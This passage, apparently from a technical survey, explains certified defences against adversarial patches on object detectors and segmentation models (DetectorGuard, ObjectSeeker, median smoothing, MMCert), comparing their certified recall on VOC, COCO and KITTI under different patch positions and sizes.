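When the classifier misses an object that the ordinary detector finds, the defence keeps the detector's result, so these misses lower certified recall but not clean performance. Clean performance suffers when the classifier marks an object where there is none, because that can set off an alarm. Xiang and Mittal tuned the classifier to avoid such marks, and average precision fell by less than one percentage point.

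They tested three collections of pictures: PASCAL VOC, which has photographs of 20 kinds of object, COCO, which has 80 kinds, and KITTI, which has street scenes taken from a car. With the widely used detector YOLOv4, false alarms occurred on 4.0% of VOC pictures, 1.6% of COCO pictures and 1.7% of KITTI pictures. At the KITTI rate, a car that checks ten pictures a second would get a false alarm about every six seconds if each picture were independent of the last. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the false alarms would probably come in bursts.

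Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could hand control back to the driver after an alarm, but this would be impractical at that rate. An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. A patch that adds evidence for an object can leave marks without a box, and the resulting alarm counts as a success under the guarantee.

#### What limits the certified recall

DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 certified 24.6% of VOC objects against one 32 × 32 patch, which covers 0.6% of the image, when the patch was far from the object. It certified 18.6% when the patch was close to the object and 7.5% when it was on the object. For COCO, the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%.

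The classifier is the weak part. When Xiang and Mittal repeated the experiment with a simulated detector that made no mistakes on unaltered pictures, the three VOC figures rose only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%. They expect better patch-resistant classifiers to raise these figures, but one of their tests suggests that this won't always happen. When they replaced the evidence-counting step with the masking step of PatchGuard, which they describe as the best method for certified classification on ImageNet, certified recall for patches on the object fell from 8.3% to 4.7%.

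*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later introduced HiCert, a classifier certificate that can guarantee a defence will detect an attack even on some pictures that the classifier gets wrong. But HiCert certifies warnings about the label of a whole picture, while DetectorGuard needs a lower limit on the evidence in every window.

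### Hiding half of the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) drops the special classifier and runs an ordinary detector on many partly hidden versions of the picture. The defender draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. Each line divides the picture into two parts, and the defender hides each part in turn, which gives 120 versions plus the original.

A patch that lies entirely on one side of a line disappears when the defender hides that side. The defender does not need to know the patch's size, shape or position in advance. Earlier masking defences for classifiers required masks that fit an assumed patch size.

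ObjectSeeker keeps any object that the detector finds in any of these versions. One version without the patch is enough, just as one flagged remnant is enough in erase-and-check. A majority vote could never give a certificate, because at least half of the versions contain some or all of the patch. Each line gives two versions, one with each side hidden. If the line misses the patch, one of the two versions still contains it, and if the line crosses the patch, both contain part of it.

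Keeping every box would list the same object dozens of times, so ObjectSeeker deletes a box found in a masked version if a box from the original picture has the same label and covers more than 60% of it. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box around it.

#### The certificate for one object

The patch can influence the merging step because the attacker controls the boxes that the detector reports for the original picture. Suppose a bus has a true box of 200 × 80 pixels (16,000 in total) and a patch is on its right end. In one version of the picture, the defender hides the right part, including the patch, and the detector finds the left half of the bus, a box of 8,000 pixels. This version is the same with or without the patch, so the attacker cannot stop the detector from finding that box.

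The attacker can get this box deleted in the merging step only if a box in the original picture is also labelled "bus" and covers more than 60% of the 8,000 pixels, which is more than 4,800 pixels of the bus. So whether or not the deletion happens, the final list contains a "bus" box that covers more than 30% of the bus.

In general, let m be a box found in a version without the patch, o the true box and τ the deletion threshold of 0.6. The final list always contains a box with the same label that covers more than

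(τ · area of m − area of m outside o) / area of o

of the object. The object has a certificate at level T if, for every allowed position of the patch, some version without the patch gives a box for which this share is above T. In the main experiments T is zero, so the reported box only has to overlap the object at all. The formula reaches that level when more than 40% of m lies inside the true box.

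The defence is the same for all patches, but the certificate holds only for the patch sizes, shapes and positions that the calculation covers. The certificate also assumes a single patch that leaves part of the object visible.

### Certified recall by patch position

Xiang and colleagues compared both defences on the same detector, YOLOR, against a square patch covering 1% of the picture. A patch counts as away from an object if it is more than 10% of the picture's height and width from it, and as on the object if any part of it overlaps the true box. Certified recall is measured at a clean recall of 80% for VOC and KITTI and 60% for COCO. DetectorGuard cannot certify labels, so the table uses the version of ObjectSeeker that also ignores them.

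| Dataset and defence | Average precision | Patch away from the object | Patch near it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, undefended | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 93.2% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| COCO, undefended | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.8% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
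| KITTI, undefended | 93.2% | – | – | – |
| KITTI, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI, ObjectSeeker | 93.0% | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |

Certifying the label too lowers ObjectSeeker's figures by about three percentage points on VOC and COCO and by almost nothing on KITTI.

The last column matters most for an attacker who wears a patterned T-shirt or can otherwise choose where the patch goes. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same for a patch that could be anywhere as for a patch on the object. Part of the reason is that almost half of the objects in COCO, and about a tenth of those in VOC, occupy less than 1% of the picture, so the patch may hide them completely.

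On VOC, as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for the two patch positions off the object but fell steadily for a patch on the object. Rectangular patches gave similar results to square ones.

ObjectSeeker needs far more computation than DetectorGuard, which takes about twice as long as an ordinary detector on one graphics card and adds almost no time on two. Xiang and colleagues brought ObjectSeeker down to 40 milliseconds per picture, but this took eight cards, smaller pictures and 10 lines in each direction instead of 30. They report a certified recall of 58.4% in this setting, compared with 58.8% at full picture size.

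### How much of the object the box must cover

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker's certified recall of 82.6% is higher than the clean recall of 80%. This is possible because certification requires only some overlap with the object, while clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5.

Xiang and colleagues also averaged certified recall over all levels of T, from any overlap to almost complete coverage. For YOLOR on VOC, with labels certified, the average was 34.5% for patches away from the object, 25.7% for patches near it and 4.35% for patches on it. At T = 0, the figures were 58.9%, 46.7% and 18.0%. A patch in the middle of an object is especially harmful because any mask that removes it also hides about half of the object. A robot steering between large obstacles needs their full outlines, though a car that only has to stop for a pedestrian may not need the pedestrian's.

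A box can have a high IoA and still be inaccurate. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defender could turn DetectorGuard's alarms into certified detections by responding to each alarm with one box per class that covers the whole image, which would give every object an IoA of 1. So a certificate based on IoA alone guarantees no more than an alarm does. ObjectSeeker is more useful in practice because it usually reports sensible boxes, but its certificate does not guarantee them.

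A second version of ObjectSeeker certifies that a final box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, which rules out oversized boxes. Boxes far from the hidden part of the picture should be nearly the same in every masked copy, so the defender handles them separately and deletes one only if another box has an IoU above 0.8 with it. Against patches away from the object, this version certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO with YOLOR. Xiang and colleagues give no such figures for patches near or on the object, which they consider much harder.

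### Small changes to the whole picture

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificate for object detectors. It covers an attacker who may alter every pixel, up to a total L2 distance, rather than place a patch. The defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, removes most of the noise with a separate network and runs an ordinary detector on each copy. It then returns the median position of each box edge over all copies.

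The median gives a much tighter guarantee than the average. Suppose the left edge of a box is at 100 pixels in every noisy copy of a picture 500 pixels wide, and the attacker's total change equals the standard deviation of the noise. The certificate for an average has to allow for extreme values elsewhere in the picture, so it guarantees only that the edge stays between about 16 and 281. The median after the attack must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the positions before it, which are both 100.

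Once each edge has a lower and an upper limit, the defender checks the 16 boxes formed by combining these limits and takes the lowest IoU with the true box. If each edge of a 100 × 100 pixel true box can move 4 pixels either way, the worst case is a box that shrinks on all four sides, with an IoU of 0.85. Chiang and colleagues treat the label as one more number and certify it only if its lower and upper limits are equal.

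If the detector finds one extra object in a noisy copy, every later box moves down the list, as later bytes do when bytes are inserted into a program file. The defence then compares the edges of different objects. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or confidence and divide them into bins by label or by region of the picture. With bins by label, an extra dog leaves the list of cars unchanged, just as padding a program's sections limits a shift to one section.

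This certificate does not protect against patches. The paper's example pictures use a total distance of 0.36, but if colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing one colour of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum takes a distance of 1. According to Xiang and Mittal, the method also lowers average precision on clean COCO images by more than 10%, while DetectorGuard lowers it by less than 1%.

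### Invented objects, extra patches and billboards

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify only that an object does not disappear. They do not cover attacks that make the detector report an object that isn't there. ObjectSeeker gives an attacker more opportunities to do this than an ordinary detector does, because the patch is visible in at least half of the masked versions of the image and a false box in any of them can reach the final list. The defender limits false boxes by requiring higher confidence for boxes from masked versions, at least 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC, but this does not guarantee protection against an attacker who chooses the patch.

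Xiang and Mittal suggest running a patch-resistant classifier on the contents of each reported box and discarding boxes that it classifies as background. They describe this as an empirical defence. It should work when the patch fills only a small part of the false box. When the patch fills most of the box, the detector may report an object where the patch is. They consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct label, but it would still be a failure if a car braked for a "pedestrian" on a poster.

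ObjectSeeker's label guarantee is limited in the same way. It ensures that the list contains a box with the right label over part of the object, but the attacker may be able to add a second box with a wrong label in the same place, and the car's software would then have to choose between them.

Using several patches at once weakens both defences. If one patch is to the upper left of an object and another to the lower right, no single line separates both from the object. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried hiding two parts of the picture at once, using all combinations of 40 masks. Against two patches of 0.5% each, they certified 51.7% of VOC objects when the patches were away from the object, 24.6% when they were near it and 5.1% when they were on it. They tested 200 pictures and only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions, so the true figures may be lower.

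Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches must be close to the object, and so to each other, to do much harm, which makes them similar to one larger patch. Their test on 50 pictures supports this only for patches away from the object, where certified recall was 27.3% in every case. They certified 8.7% of objects with one 32 × 32 patch on the object, but only 5.0% with two 16 × 16 patches on it, which together cover half the area of the larger patch. They checked only a sixteenth of the possible pairs of positions for the two patches.

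Patches in real scenes may also be larger than 1% of the picture. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested detectors in simulated street scenes with billboard patches that filled 4% to 8% of the picture. Three attacks lowered the average precision of Mask R-CNN, an ordinary detector, from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%. The paper's own defence, which has no certificate, kept average precision above 39%. ObjectSeeker's certified recall depends least on patch size when the patch is beside the object, as a billboard usually is, but the paper did not include ObjectSeeker in the comparison.

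However, the certificates are stricter than a real poster requires. They assume that the attacker can set every pixel of the patch to any value, but the printer's colours and the light in the street limit how a printed patch can look.

### Labels for pixels and for several sensors

Segmentation avoids the problem of comparing lists because every version of a picture gets one label per pixel, so a defender can compare the versions pixel by pixel. Demasked Smoothing, a method by Yatsura and colleagues, produces certificates for any existing segmentation model without extra training. The shares of certified pixels reported earlier are averages on ADE20K, a dataset of pictures with a label for each pixel.

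A pixel certificate does not translate directly into one for objects. If the method certifies recovery for half of the pixels in a street scene, those pixels may all belong to the road and the sky, and a distant pedestrian may have none. A defender who cares about pedestrians would have to report the certified share of pedestrian pixels separately.

*MMCert* (2024) extends smoothing by removal to models that combine several kinds of input, such as a camera picture and a second sensor's measurements. The defender draws reduced versions of the combined input, runs the model on each and takes a vote. If the defender chooses the kept elements separately for each sensor, the chance that a version contains no altered values is the product of the chances for each sensor. For example, if two sensors each supply 10,000 values and a reduced version keeps 100 from each, an attacker who alters 20 values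 in one sensor leaves about 82% of the versions unaffected. Altering 20 in both leaves about 67% unaffected, and a prediction with 90% of the vote survives either attack.

*MMCert* reports better results than ordinary ablation on two tasks with fixed sets of answers, recognising emotions and marking the road in a scene. Its road certificate would therefore help identify where a car can drive, but it does not guarantee that a detector using the same sensors would list a vehicle that an attacker has hidden.
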